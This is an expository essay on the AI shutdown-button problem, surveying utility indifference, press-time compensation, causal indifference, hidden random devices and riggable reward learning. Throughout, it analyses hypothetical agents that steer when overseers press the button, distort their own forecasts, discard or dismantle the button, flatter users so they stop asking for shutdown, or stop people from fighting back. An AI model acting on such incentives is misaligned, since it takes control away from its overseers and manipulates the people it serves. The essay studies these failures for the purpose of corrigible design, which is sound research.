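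Designers also probably shouldn't want the sane pure bets condition. Another commenter imagined an AI trying to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer and makes them love the AI. Suppose the chance that the button is pressed is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner. The condition then requires the AI to prefer the virus. The two plans count as equally safe under the condition because the probabilities match, even though the virus prevents a press by changing what people want.

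### Accurate weights and different goals

The formula for a single utility function suggests setting w equal to p. Actions change p, so a constant w can't match it for every action. If w did match p for every action the agent is considering, an agent with only one goal would score those actions correctly, but an agent with two different goals would still have a reason to correlate.

Suppose the button switches the agent from collecting paperclips to collecting staples, and people press it half the time. A fair coin determines whether the agent receives a paperclip or a staple. An item is worth 1 if it suits the agent's final goal and 0 if it doesn't. With w = p = 0.5, and no connection between the coin and the button, the agent scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent can connect them so that a paperclip arrives exactly when nobody presses the button, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 =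 1. Both expectations rise from 0.5 to 1, as Carey said they would, but now because the two goals differ.

The agent could connect the button and the coin in two ways. It could let the button control the coin, so that the agent receives whatever suits the goal people have chosen. This is harmless, and arguably what an obedient agent should do. Or it could let the coin control the button, so that the button goes down whenever a staple arrives, regardless of what people wanted, which takes the decision away from them.

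| Outcome | No connection | Button controls coin | Coin controls button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press, paperclip | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No press, staple | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, paperclip | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, staple | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two columns are the same, and the chances of a press and of a paperclip are both one half throughout. A rule that depends only on each combination's probability and utility therefore can't permit one connection and forbid the other. The example comes from someone who had proposed a related rule on an alignment forum. Under that rule, the agent settles on a compromise between two goals so that it gains nothing by moving the button. After thinking of this pair of cases, the proposer called the approach irreparably flawed and concluded that a working rule must take account of cause and effect. A rule based on interventions does so, because forcing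 the button down changes the coin only if the button controls it.

It is possible to say exactly how much the agent gains. Compare an arrangement in which the button is independent of everything else with one in which it isn't, keeping p and the overall expected value of each goal the same. When w = p, the score rises by

p × (1 − p) × [E(U_N − U_S | no press) − E(U_N − U_S | press)]

If U_N and U_S are the same function, this is zero. Otherwise the agent gains by arranging for people to press when U_S is high relative to U_N. In the coin example, the difference between the goals is +1 when a paperclip arrives and −1 when a staple does, so the gain is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

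An ordinary shutdown button creates the same motive. Suppose a ticket is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 under U_N, shutting down is worth 4 either way, and people press the button half the time. If the presses are independent of the ticket, the agent scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. If it takes over the button and presses only after a loss, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, although the true chance of a press is still one half. An agent that switches goals when the button is pressed would also gain 2.5, since its formula is the same when w = p. Setting the fixed weight to the true probability therefore removes the agent's reason to change how often the button is pressed, but the agent still has a reason to control when it is pressed.

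### Learning a goal without steering the result

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes the same problem in agents that learn their goals from people, whose answers take the place of the button. Ideally, an AI would be indifferent between worlds where people choose one utility function for it and worlds where they choose another, but this kind of indifference allows infinite improbability drives.

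Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives an example based on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can produce three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before acting. It can also ask which goal is correct. If it doesn't ask, it produces three of the easier one and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it knows that anyone it asks will name the harder goal as correct, asking would lead it to produce one of the right thing, which is worth 1, so it avoids asking.

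Before the agent learns which goal is harder, the chance that cake is correct is one half whether or not it asks. Asking only changes which goal is correct in which circumstances. Armstrong therefore adds the stronger requirement that, given any fact, the agent's expected belief about the correct goal must not depend on what the agent does. In this example, the agent would have to believe from the start that death is correct if cake is easy, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

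Taken literally, the requirement is too strict. A cake is evidence about the right goal if the agent asks first and bakes it when cake is the right goal, but not if the agent bakes it regardless of the answer. The requirement would forbid this difference, along with both ways of connecting the coin and the button, including the harmless one. Armstrong acknowledges that designers may have to restrict the facts the requirement covers.

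*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) draws the distinction differently. In the paper, a reward function serves as a utility function, assigning a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent learns which reward function to follow while it is acting, so its actions can affect what it learns.

They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't change the average result. More exactly, from any point in a history, the expected reward function at the end must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. A process is riggable if some policy shifts this average. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out about something that the environment has already settled. Each possible environment must then come with its own probabilities for the correct reward function, and the agent's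 beliefs after any history must satisfy

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum runs over possible environments. The agent's actions can affect which environment it believes it is in, but not which reward function is correct in each one.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the mother would certainly recommend banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either parent.

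The case in between shows why an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the parents make up their minds independently, and each is equally likely to recommend either career. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. Now take a family where the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. If the process only revealed something about the environment, there would be a fixed probability that banking is correct for this family. But the child becomes certain of banking after asking the mother, which requires that probability to be 1, and certain of medicine after asking the father, which requires it to be 0. No probability can be both, so the process is influenceable.

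These definitions also distinguish the two ways of connecting the coin and the button. Suppose people are going to press the button and the coin is going to deliver a paperclip. If the button controls the coin, the agent collects staples, as people intended, and receives a staple. Its goal depends only on what people decided, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the coin controls the button, the agent collects paperclips, although it would have collected staples had it left the button alone. The process is still unriggable, because each goal comes up half the time, but the agent has influenced it.

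An unriggable process can still allow an agent to reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and its reward function gives it 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, each reward function has a probability of one half. Since losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent makes the swap and then tries to lose. If it would otherwise win half its games, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

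An agent with a riggable process can also give up reward on every possible goal. Suppose that the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better under either function. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker's function, while asking the father yields 1 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process can lead to one under some relabeling of the reward functions.

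An experiment tested these ideas on a small grid, using a simple learning algorithm. The money was one square north of the agent, the doctor's stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The experiment compared an agent that accepted the first answer it got with one that treated only the mother's answer as correct. When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the first agent learned to ask the father, because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Judged by what the mother would have said, its actual reward was 2.45, because the parents disagreed half the time and it then fetched the wrong thing. The second agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

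When both parents were certain to say doctor, the first agent learned to ask neither. Its learning process gave the two reward functions equal probability until it asked, so it went straight for the money and expected a reward of 4.9. By the correct standard, it earned −0.1, while the second agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

Another of their theorems shows how to build, for every unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one that produces the same behaviour, given a large enough set of possible environments. But the new process may learn about peculiar goals. In the version for the independent parents, if both would say banker, the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The chess player that tries to lose also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that behaves identically. Whether an uninfluenceable process is any good therefore depends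 on whether it learns about the facts its designers had in mind.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate how to choose such facts with a reward function written on paper and placed in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever will be there in an hour, it can write the note itself. The designers can avoid this by telling it to maximise what would have been there in an hour if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

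Such an instruction is hard to combine with a shutdown button. People want to press the button in response to what the agent does, including things they could not have foreseen before switching it on. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, people would have to specify rigorously, in advance, which facts determine the goal.

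## Compensation calculated at the moment of the press

The lottery trick fails if the designers wait until somebody presses the button to calculate the compensation. They can then use everything that has happened, so an agent holding a losing ticket gets only what a loser could have expected.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints parts of the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explained this rule with an example set in London. Bob is travelling to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and reaching the bridge no longer earns him anything. The device records his location, estimates how long each journey would take from there in the current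 traffic, and adjusts his payment so that he can expect the same total as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10. The device doesn't have to calculate the payment itself, since Bob's contract could list every case in advance or an actuary could work out the amount afterwards.

If h is everything that has happened up to the press, the compensation is

C(h) = V(U_N | h) − V(U_S | h)

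where V is the utility the agent can expect from that point on if it pursues the goal in question. After a press it expects V(U_S | h) + C(h), which equals V(U_N | h), the amount it could have expected by carrying on.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, defined compensation in this way for an agent that changes goals at a set time. They proved that the agent acts optimally for the first goal before the change and optimally for the second goal after it. In their example, a robot at a concert first hands out wristbands to people it thinks are adults, then sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are under age, and the robot judges correctly from their looks two times in three. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if it got that visitor wrong. It earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with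 a wristband. If the robot adds up the points from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to visitors it thinks are adults. Compensation calculated between the two jobs cancels the points from drinks and leaves only the penalties. The robot then loses an average of 1/200 of a point per visitor if it gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it gives them only to visitors it thinks are adults, so it does the latter.

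### A flood on the way to the bridge

Suppose it is ten o'clock and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge, but there is a 25% chance that a flood will make the trip take 60 minutes. The cathedral is 30 minutes away in any weather. Bob earns £100 at the bridge if the road stays clear and £60 if it floods, so his expected earnings there are £90.

If the button is pressed after the road has flooded, he would earn £90 at the cathedral, but the device would deduct £30, leaving him with the £60 he could have earned at the bridge. He therefore has no reason to press the button or to frighten Alice into pressing it.

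Now suppose the contract uses averaged compensation, fixed when Bob makes his plan. Before anyone knows the weather, Bob asks a friend to press the button if the road floods and not otherwise. The road is then clear whenever nobody presses, so the contract calculates his earnings from carrying on as £100 and adds £10 to the £90 he earns at the cathedral.

| Road | Chance | Bob's pay with no press | After a press, compensation calculated then | With the friend's help, averaged compensation |
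|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | £100 | £100 | £100 (no press) |
| Flooded | 25% | £60 | £60 | £100 (press) |

The arrangement raises Bob's expected pay from £90 to £100 under the averaged rule, so he would give his friend up to £10 for helping. Under the press-time rule his expected pay stays at £90, so he would give nothing.

The averaged rule ignores floods that lead to a press, while the press-time rule counts them at their true probability. If the button can be pressed at only one point, the value of a plan under the press-time rule is

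E(U | plan) = Σ P(h | plan) × V(U_N | h)

The sum includes everything that might have happened by that point, whether or not anyone then presses. An agent following this rule plans as if a press would change nothing, but still expects setbacks as often as they actually occur.

### Who knows about the flood

The calculation has to include whatever the press depends on. Armstrong discussed this with a commenter on one of his blog posts. In the commenter's example, an AI receives between 1 and 10 units of material with equal probability. It can then press a button that changes its goal from paperclips to staples, before making one object per unit. A rule that gives equal weight to expected staples if it presses and expected paperclips if it doesn't favours pressing only when the AI has 10 units. The AI then has 10 units when it presses and an average of 5 when it doesn't, so this policy scores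 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, although the AI receives 5.5 units on average whatever it does.

Armstrong replied that his compensation would depend on the material the AI held. With n units at the time of the press, it would be

C(n) = E(paperclip utility | goal unchanged, n units) − E(staple utility | goal changed, n units)

Both terms equal n, so the AI ends up with n whether or not it presses. This holds for every n, so the AI gains nothing by choosing when to press.

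The commenter then imagined an AI that never learns n, builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives the material, which can now be used only for paperclips, but after a press it can make 42 staples without any material. The AI tells the helper to press if it gets 5 units or fewer. When the helper doesn't press, it has 8 units on average, so compensation based on those cases makes the plan worth 8 instead of 5.5. Armstrong answered that he had defined his terms loosely. In his scheme, a press has a small chance of failing to change the goal, and the compensation is based on presses that fail. The helper has 3 units on average when it presses, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. The commenter accepted this.

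Bob could exploit the same gap if his friend can see the road but the device has no information about floods. The friend presses exactly when the road floods, and the device must estimate what Bob would have earned at the bridge. If it uses only evenings when nobody presses, its estimate is £100, and the trick works as before. If it averages over all evenings, its estimate is £90, and the plan is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 90 = £97.50, which is still more than £90. To get the correct figure, £60, the device must treat the press as evidence of a flood and then calculate what Bob would have earned if he had walked on regardless.

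Calculating compensation at the moment of the press means forecasting a world in which people have every reason to press and don't. This is easy when the reason is a flood, because redirecting Bob has no effect on the water, but harder when people press because of something the agent is doing. Suppose overseers see smoke coming from an AI's factory and are about to press. If we assume in the forecast that they saw no smoke, the AI gets credit for a sound factory. Assuming instead that they saw the smoke and did nothing means predicting what happens when people behave very strangely. Armstrong's failing button makes the forecast well defined, but people would react to the failure too.

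The calculation must also use the agent's own beliefs, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. Suppose the road is clear and the device allows 30 minutes for the trip to the cathedral, but Bob knows a short cut that takes 15. After a press he would earn £105 at the cathedral plus £10 in compensation, which is £15 more than he would get at the bridge, so he would go looking for Alice.

### Tampering with the forecast

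If the compensation relies on the agent's own forecasts, the agent can gain by distorting them. Suppose Bob's phone makes the estimates and he expects a press. He could alter the phone to underestimate the journey to the bridge by a minute and overestimate the journey to the cathedral by a minute, which would raise his compensation from £10 to £12. Armstrong noted that an agent has a reason to limit such changes, because it will need the same forecasts to make decisions later, but it can still gain from small distortions.

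His proposed remedy, double indifference, adds a second compensation whenever the agent changes its forecasting method. For one such change followed by one change of goal, it is

D = E_old(C_old) − E_old(C_new)

Here C_old and C_new are the compensation that the old and new methods would calculate for the change of goal, and E_old is the old method's expectation. Bob's tampering raises the compensation from £10 to £12, so D is −£2 and he gains nothing. Armstrong didn't want to cancel every effect of a new method, since the new method might be more accurate. For example, if Bob buys a better map, he can keep the time it saves him.

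Armstrong also proved that D is always zero if the average estimate each method predicts for a later method equals its own current estimate, which means that E_old(E_new(X)) = E_old(X) for any quantity X. A better map meets this condition if Bob can't tell in advance whether it will raise or lower his estimates, and ordinary indifference is then enough. The general formula adds up compensation for all later changes, and Armstrong left open exactly when those sums converge.

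The paperclip exchange began as a reply to this proposal. The commenter thought the main problem with indifference was the agent's ability to choose which cases lead to a press, and asked whether double indifference solved it. Armstrong answered that the first compensation already deals with that problem, and that the second is meant to protect the forecasts.

### Going by what people would have chosen

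Compensation normally treats one goal as the standard and adjusts the other to match it. Armstrong looked for a method that would treat two goals alike when people have yet to choose between them. One option is to adjust both to an average of their values, weighted by the probability that people will choose each goal. But at the moment of the choice, one probability is close to 1 and the other to 0, so the average almost equals the value of the chosen goal and the agent gets almost no compensation. Adjusting earlier, after each of the agent's actions, lets the agent use the lottery trick again.

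Armstrong's alternative, stratified indifference, sorts possible futures by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. It then judges each group by the goal people would have chosen:

S(a) = P(u | default) × E(u | a, people would have chosen u) + P(v | default) × E(v | a, people would have chosen v)

In his example, people are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the prize to raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. Without the prize, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. The AI could let people choose freely or make them choose u exactly when the ticket wins.

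| | People choose freely | AI ties the choice to the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Value of u where people would have chosen u | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of v where people would have chosen v | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Stratified score | 0.325 | 0.3 |
| Score with fixed weights of one half | 0.325 | 0.75 |

Tying the choice to the ticket lowers the stratified score because, when the ticket wins and people would have chosen v, the AI makes them choose u and spends the prize on u, which leaves v at 0.5. The rule doesn't penalise honest improvements, though. An action that guaranteed values of 1 for u and 0.5 for v would score 0.75, even if the chance of people choosing u fell to 10% for unrelated reasons. In that case, the chance of each choice and the value of each goal when chosen would be the same as in the lottery plan.

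But an agent like this may disobey the people actually present. One commenter imagined that people are either patient or impatient, and that only impatient people would shut down an AI that does nothing. The AI then tries to find out which kind it is dealing with. If patient people press the button because of something the AI has done, it may ignore them. Armstrong himself noted that the agent has no particular desire to keep the mechanism through which people choose its goal, and that it isn't reflectively stable, although compensation could make it so.

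### What Bob won't do

Bob obeys every press but does nothing to prepare for one. Suppose a different route to the bridge takes 21 minutes instead of 20, but would leave him 10 minutes from the cathedral instead of 30 if the button is pressed. With an even chance of a press, this route would save an average of 10 minutes on the way to the cathedral and add one minute on the way to the bridge. Bob won't take it, because the device would compensate him for a long walk to the cathedral but not for reaching the bridge a minute late.

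Armstrong proved in 2015 that an indifferent agent will even pass up a gain now for a larger one that it knows it will never collect, because its goal will have changed by then. He also acknowledged that such an agent will give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. He argued that indifference requires this, though it may still be undesirable.

Bob has no reason to look after his receiver either. If he could walk slightly faster without it, he would leave it behind. Armstrong noted that an indifferent AI may take its button apart for raw materials, and concluded that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which the agent calculates its compensation when it reaches a state where people can shut it down. The agent goes to that state and lets people shut it down if avoiding it would be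 slightly worse, but avoids it if doing so would be slightly better. The agent also has no reason to give its subagents a button. The paper suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. That would remove the gain from avoiding the button, but it is close to the averaged formula, which allows the lottery trick.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the compensation itself without gaining or losing anything. They suggest making it more stable by letting the agent keep a small share ε of what it expects under the new goal:

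C(h) = V(U_N | h) − (1 − ε) × V(U_S | h)

With ε at 1% and £90 at the cathedral, a press becomes worth an extra 90p to Bob. That gives him a reason to keep the receiver, but also a reason to spend up to 54 seconds getting someone to press the button. It gives him little reason to prepare for a press. Even if he knew one was coming, he would give up a minute on the way to the bridge only if that saved him more than 100 minutes on the way to the cathedral. A smaller ε would weaken both his reason to seek a press and his reason to keep the receiver.

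Bob has no incentive to cause or avoid a press, so he would not take care to prevent accidental ones. If pushing past Alice would save him a second and had an even chance of knocking the button, he would push past her. He could then end up at the cathedral when she wanted him at the bridge.

Compensating one agent for a press doesn't stop other agents from trying to cause it. A later blog post, *Indifference*, extends the method to several agents whose goals can change at every step. In its example, two self-driving cars are practising on an icy track for a race in the tropics. If a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and compensates it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because the braked car loses. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and each car has an even chance of winning. Forcing a rival onto the ice raises a car's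 expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The extended method deducts 0.5 from that car and gives 0.5 to its rival, so neither gains by causing a skid.

One commenter objected that this requires designers to know a lot about every agent, and that a new agent could upset the balance. The method also assumes two things that the post leaves open: an agreed definition of optimal behaviour for agents that respond to one another, and an account of what each would do if the others had behaved differently.

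### Is the problem solved?

The commenter who came up with Bob and Alice thought of the idea within minutes, then found it was very similar to Armstrong's utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news. The commenter thinks it fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the switch, and wondered why the book's website treats the problem as open, given that Soares had taken part in the earlier discussions. Holtman similarly argues that the design in the 2015 corrigibility paper failed but that Armstrong's 2017 design is correct.

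The website's argument about setbacks doesn't refute this claim, because Bob gains nothing by making presses coincide with setbacks, as long as the compensation calculation includes whatever led to the press.

But *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a broader problem, which is to build an agent that preserves the code for switching goals, leaves the button intact, and installs the same button in any robots it builds. Bob would leave his receiver behind to save a second. If he hired a runner to go to the bridge for him, he wouldn't pay a penny extra to give the runner a receiver. So someone who calls the problem open can accept everything the commenter says about Bob's incentives and still point out that Bob fails these requirements.

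The disagreement is partly about what corrigibility should include. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it doesn't encourage actions that avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. Bob meets this definition as long as avoiding the signal doesn't save him any time. Some designers might also prefer an agent that takes no active part in its own shutdown to one that rebuilds a broken button unprompted. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the agent a separate reason to preserve access to its off switch. This is one of five terms in the agent's utility function, along with deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that a lower-ranked term can't outweigh a higher one. If Bob's contract ranked keeping his receiver working above punctuality in this way, he would maintain it even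 if that made him late.

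## Fixing the button by intervention or by a rare random event

Compensation calculated at the moment of the press stops Bob from gaming the button, but he still plans as if a press would change nothing. Fixed weights on both outcomes make an agent prepare for a press, but they also reward it for tying presses to its luck. Putting the same weights on interventions keeps the preparation and removes that reward:

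V(a) = w × E(U_N | a, do(no press)) + (1 − w) × E(U_S | a, do(press))

One plan combines the lottery ticket, worth 1 on average, with the device that presses the button if the ticket loses. When the button is forced to stay up, the device can't press it, and the ticket still loses 99 times in 100. With equal weights and shutdown worth 4, the plan scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, the same as the ticket alone. A safe project worth 90 scores 47, so the agent chooses the project. If the same weights were applied to conditional expectations, the plan would score 52 and the agent would choose it instead.

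The agent also stops relying on its overseers to hide its failures, so it prefers the safe plan worth 9 to a plan with a 20% chance of a serious fault. It also gains nothing by frightening the user after every setback, because setbacks are equally common whichever way the button is forced.

The rule distinguishes between the two ways of connecting the button to a coin that delivers a paperclip or a staple. If the button controls the coin, forcing the button up brings a paperclip and forcing it down brings a staple, so the score stays at 1. If the coin controls the button, forcing the button leaves the coin fair, so the right item arrives half the time and the score falls to 1/2, which the agent could get with no connection.

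### Preparing for a press

Someone who reinvented the rule on a forum illustrated it with an AI that has to fill a cauldron. The AI's model of the world is a causal graph with arrows pointing to its stop button. The designer deletes those arrows and sets the button to "not pressed". The AI then has no reason to break the button or to press it, so it fills the cauldron.

But suppose a circuit breaker is broken, and the stop button won't work until the AI repairs it. An AI that assumes nobody will press the button regards the repair as a waste of time. The remedy is to set the chance of a press to 50%. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 10 without the repair and 9 with it, and after a press the AI gets 4 if it has made the repair and 0 if it hasn't. Making the repair scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, and skipping it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI will also give up a little value to find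 out whether somebody has pressed the button. It won't go out of its way to press the button, though it might step on one left on the floor.

*Human Control* calls this rule causal indifference and credits it to 2016 work by Jessica Taylor. Carey and Everitt prove that it can produce an agent that obeys shutdown requests, under weaker assumptions than utility indifference needs. Utility indifference needs shutdown to remain possible whatever the agent did earlier, while causal indifference only needs some obedient plan to exist, because the agent has a reason to choose it.

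The proof relies on a large penalty for failing to shut down. Suppose no two plans differ by more than 20 under U_N, and any plan that ever disobeys a forced request does so at least 1% of the time. If the penalty is above 2,000, every disobedient plan loses more than 20 on average, so an obedient plan beats it. Because the rule forces the request, it also guarantees obedience to requests that would never arise in practice, while utility indifference guarantees obedience only to requests that people might actually make.

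Both proofs assume that the agent's preferred plan leaves people able to judge when they should ask for a shutdown, but the rule does not guarantee this. The running example in *Human Control* is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Suppose flattery adds one minute to each conversation and leaves half of those who ought to stop too charmed to ask. If the designers hold the request fixed, the lost requests count neither for nor against flattery, so the chatbot flatters people to gain the extra minute. Carey and Everitt give a formal counterexample with this structure, in which the agent manipulates the user and then obeys the user's instructions. The user's expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than if the agent had shut down at once.

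A commenter on *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* proposed the same formula under the name causal utility mixing, with weights that reflect how worried the designers are at the start. The commenter believed it handled every counterexample they knew of, including the asteroid. Under this formula, the agent gains nothing by committing to press the button if the asteroid hits, because the chance of a hit stays at 99% whichever way the agent's model sets the button.

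The same commenter took the virus that makes people love the AI as a reason to use counterfactuals, but the formula helps less here. Under the formula, the virus scores no higher for keeping the button up. But if it also raises intelligence sooner than careful studies would, it still scores higher than they do with the button forced up. The agent will then release the virus unless U_S penalizes it enough.

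### A die behind the button

Taylor's hidden three-sided die imitates these interventions with hardware. On rare occasions the die blocks the button or pushes it down, and the agent's utility counts only on those occasions.

On an ordinary run, the agent obeys the button even though its choices won't affect its score. If it sees the button go down, either a person pressed it or the die roll triggered it. The agent's choices affect its score only in the second case, where it is scored by U_S, so it pursues U_S. If the button stays up, the same reasoning leads it to pursue U_N.

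Until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it tries to do well under both goals. It gathers resources that are useful for either one and puts off important decisions. This may be inconvenient for designers who want work done in the meantime, and the agent could cause other problems by accumulating resources.

The designers must keep the die hidden from the agent. If the agent learned that the die had landed on its third side, it would know that its actions could not affect its score, and under the formula it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

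A real device also has to do some harm. If each mechanism operates with probability one in a thousand, then one in a thousand presses by people who want to stop the agent won't move the button, and the agent will carry on with U_N. Designers can reduce these failures by making the mechanism rarer, but that has a drawback, discussed later.

### A signal that occasionally gets lost

Armstrong's original proposal interferes with the signal rather than the button. If somebody presses the button, the signal nearly always gets through (X = 1), but there is a small chance that it gets lost (X = 0) and the agent keeps its ordinary goal. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) generalizes this method. Designers pick a random event that the AI can't manipulate, make whatever they care about depend on it, and define "what would have happened otherwise" as the other outcome of that event.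 The event could be a chaotic process, a recorded but unrevealed past result, or perhaps something about the AI's own decisions that it has no access to.

Nate Soares worried that choosing actions this way would just be causal decision theory. Armstrong replied that he wanted a substitute for conditioning on "nobody pressed the button" that would be harder to hack, and didn't mean it for the agent's own choices.

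To see what the agent maximises, suppose it gets U_N unless somebody presses and the signal gets through. In that case it gets U_S plus the compensation

C(a) = E(U_N | a, press, X = 0) − E(U_S | a, press, X = 1)

After a press with a lost signal, the agent expects E(U_N | a, press, X = 0). After a press with a working signal, the two U_S terms cancel and it expects the same amount. So its overall score is

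V(a) = P(no press | a) × E(U_N | a, no press) + P(press | a) × E(U_N | a, press, X = 0)

If people press half the time and one signal in a thousand gets lost, the agent plans with these probabilities:

| Case | True probability | Probability in the agent's planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses, signal lost | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses, signal gets through | 0.4995 | 0 |

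The rule removes the most common kind of press and raises the probability of the rare kind to compensate. But the overall chance of a press does not change, and a press is still evidence of whatever caused it. This defeats the lottery plan, which has an expected value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Taylor's die also defeats the lottery plan, because when the die moves the button, the button's position no longer shows whether the ticket won. With Armstrong's signal, by contrast, the agent knows that a press means a losing ticket and expects to still have that ticket afterward.

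### The independence the event needs

All this depends on the agent having no influence over X. If it can interfere with the wire, it can make sure that somebody presses the button, and arrange for the signal to get lost if the lottery ticket wins and to get through if the ticket loses. Every case with a press and a lost signal is then a case with a winning ticket, so the agent values the plan at 100, and the infinite improbability drive works through the wire instead of the button.

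To rule this out, the chance of each outcome must be the same whatever the agent does and whatever has happened beforehand:

P(X = 0 | a, everything before X) = P(X = 0)

"Everything" includes whether somebody presses the button, whether the ticket wins, and anything the agent's helpers do. The same condition applies to Taylor's die. The event only has to be independent of what comes before it, so a lost signal or a stuck button can still have any number of effects afterwards.

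Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss partly because the measurement's probability stays constant. An already recorded result is riskier by this standard, since the agent might find the record or work out what it contains.

Independence also makes the compensation easier to calculate. Armstrong proved that the agent can begin with one correction for a large group of histories and split the group later, as it learns to tell the histories apart, without invalidating its earlier calculations. People who have only a crude version of the AI's utility function can use this result to check that the corrections are still working. For any group of histories they can distinguish, the average corrected utility should be the same for X = 1 as for X = 0.

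### Bad bets

An agent that cares only about the runs where the die moves the button will plan as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether somebody pushes it. But in nearly all actual runs, the button goes down exactly when somebody pushes it, so anyone who knows how the agent reasons can make money from the difference.

Suppose people push the button half the time, and money is worth the same to the agent under either goal. Somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button stays up after a push or goes down without one, and costs 1 otherwise. If each mechanism operates one time in a thousand, the bet pays off once in a thousand runs and loses 0.996 on average. But in the runs that count toward the agent's decision, the die sets the button whether or not anybody pushes, so the bet pays off half the time. The agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts.

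The interrupted signal leads to a worse bet. Suppose the chance of losing a signal is one in 10^100, and the agent owns assets worth 100. It offers a deal to a businessperson with assets worth 1,000. The agent will have somebody press its button. If the signal gets through, the businessperson takes everything the agent owns, and if the signal is lost, the agent takes everything the businessperson owns. The businessperson sees an almost certain gain of 100 and agrees. The agent plans as if the signal is lost whenever the button is pressed, so it expects to end up with 1,100, but the signal gets through and it loses everything.

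The bet wastes money, and it also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, because the agent can't place the bet without one. The designers chose the rule so that the agent would have no such reason. In the 2010 comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong had already described how rewards enter the calculation. A reward promised for X = 0 raises the agent's utility even if X turns out to be 1, while a reward promised for X = 1 has no effect on it. The businessperson offers the agent a reward for X = 0 and collects from it when X = 1.

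The impossibility proof about the courier and the war also applies to interventions. The bets depend only on who wins the war, so forcing a win for Northland gives the same payoffs as conditioning on one, and the agent still bets on the side it has just helped to lose. Whoever reinvented the rule with the cauldron later marked the design as obsolete for a related reason: it makes the wrong side bets on whether somebody will press the button.

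Even if a designer forbids the agent to gamble with bookmakers, the agent can still make bad bets through its other plans. Any plan that pays off only if the button does not respond to the people pushing it is a bet of the same kind, and some of these plans involve those people.

### People whose button doesn't work

If people push the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent by other means, perhaps with bombs, and the agent would then do worse under U_N. Half of the agent's score comes from runs in which the button can't go down, so the agent has a reason to stop people from fighting back. Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing this out.

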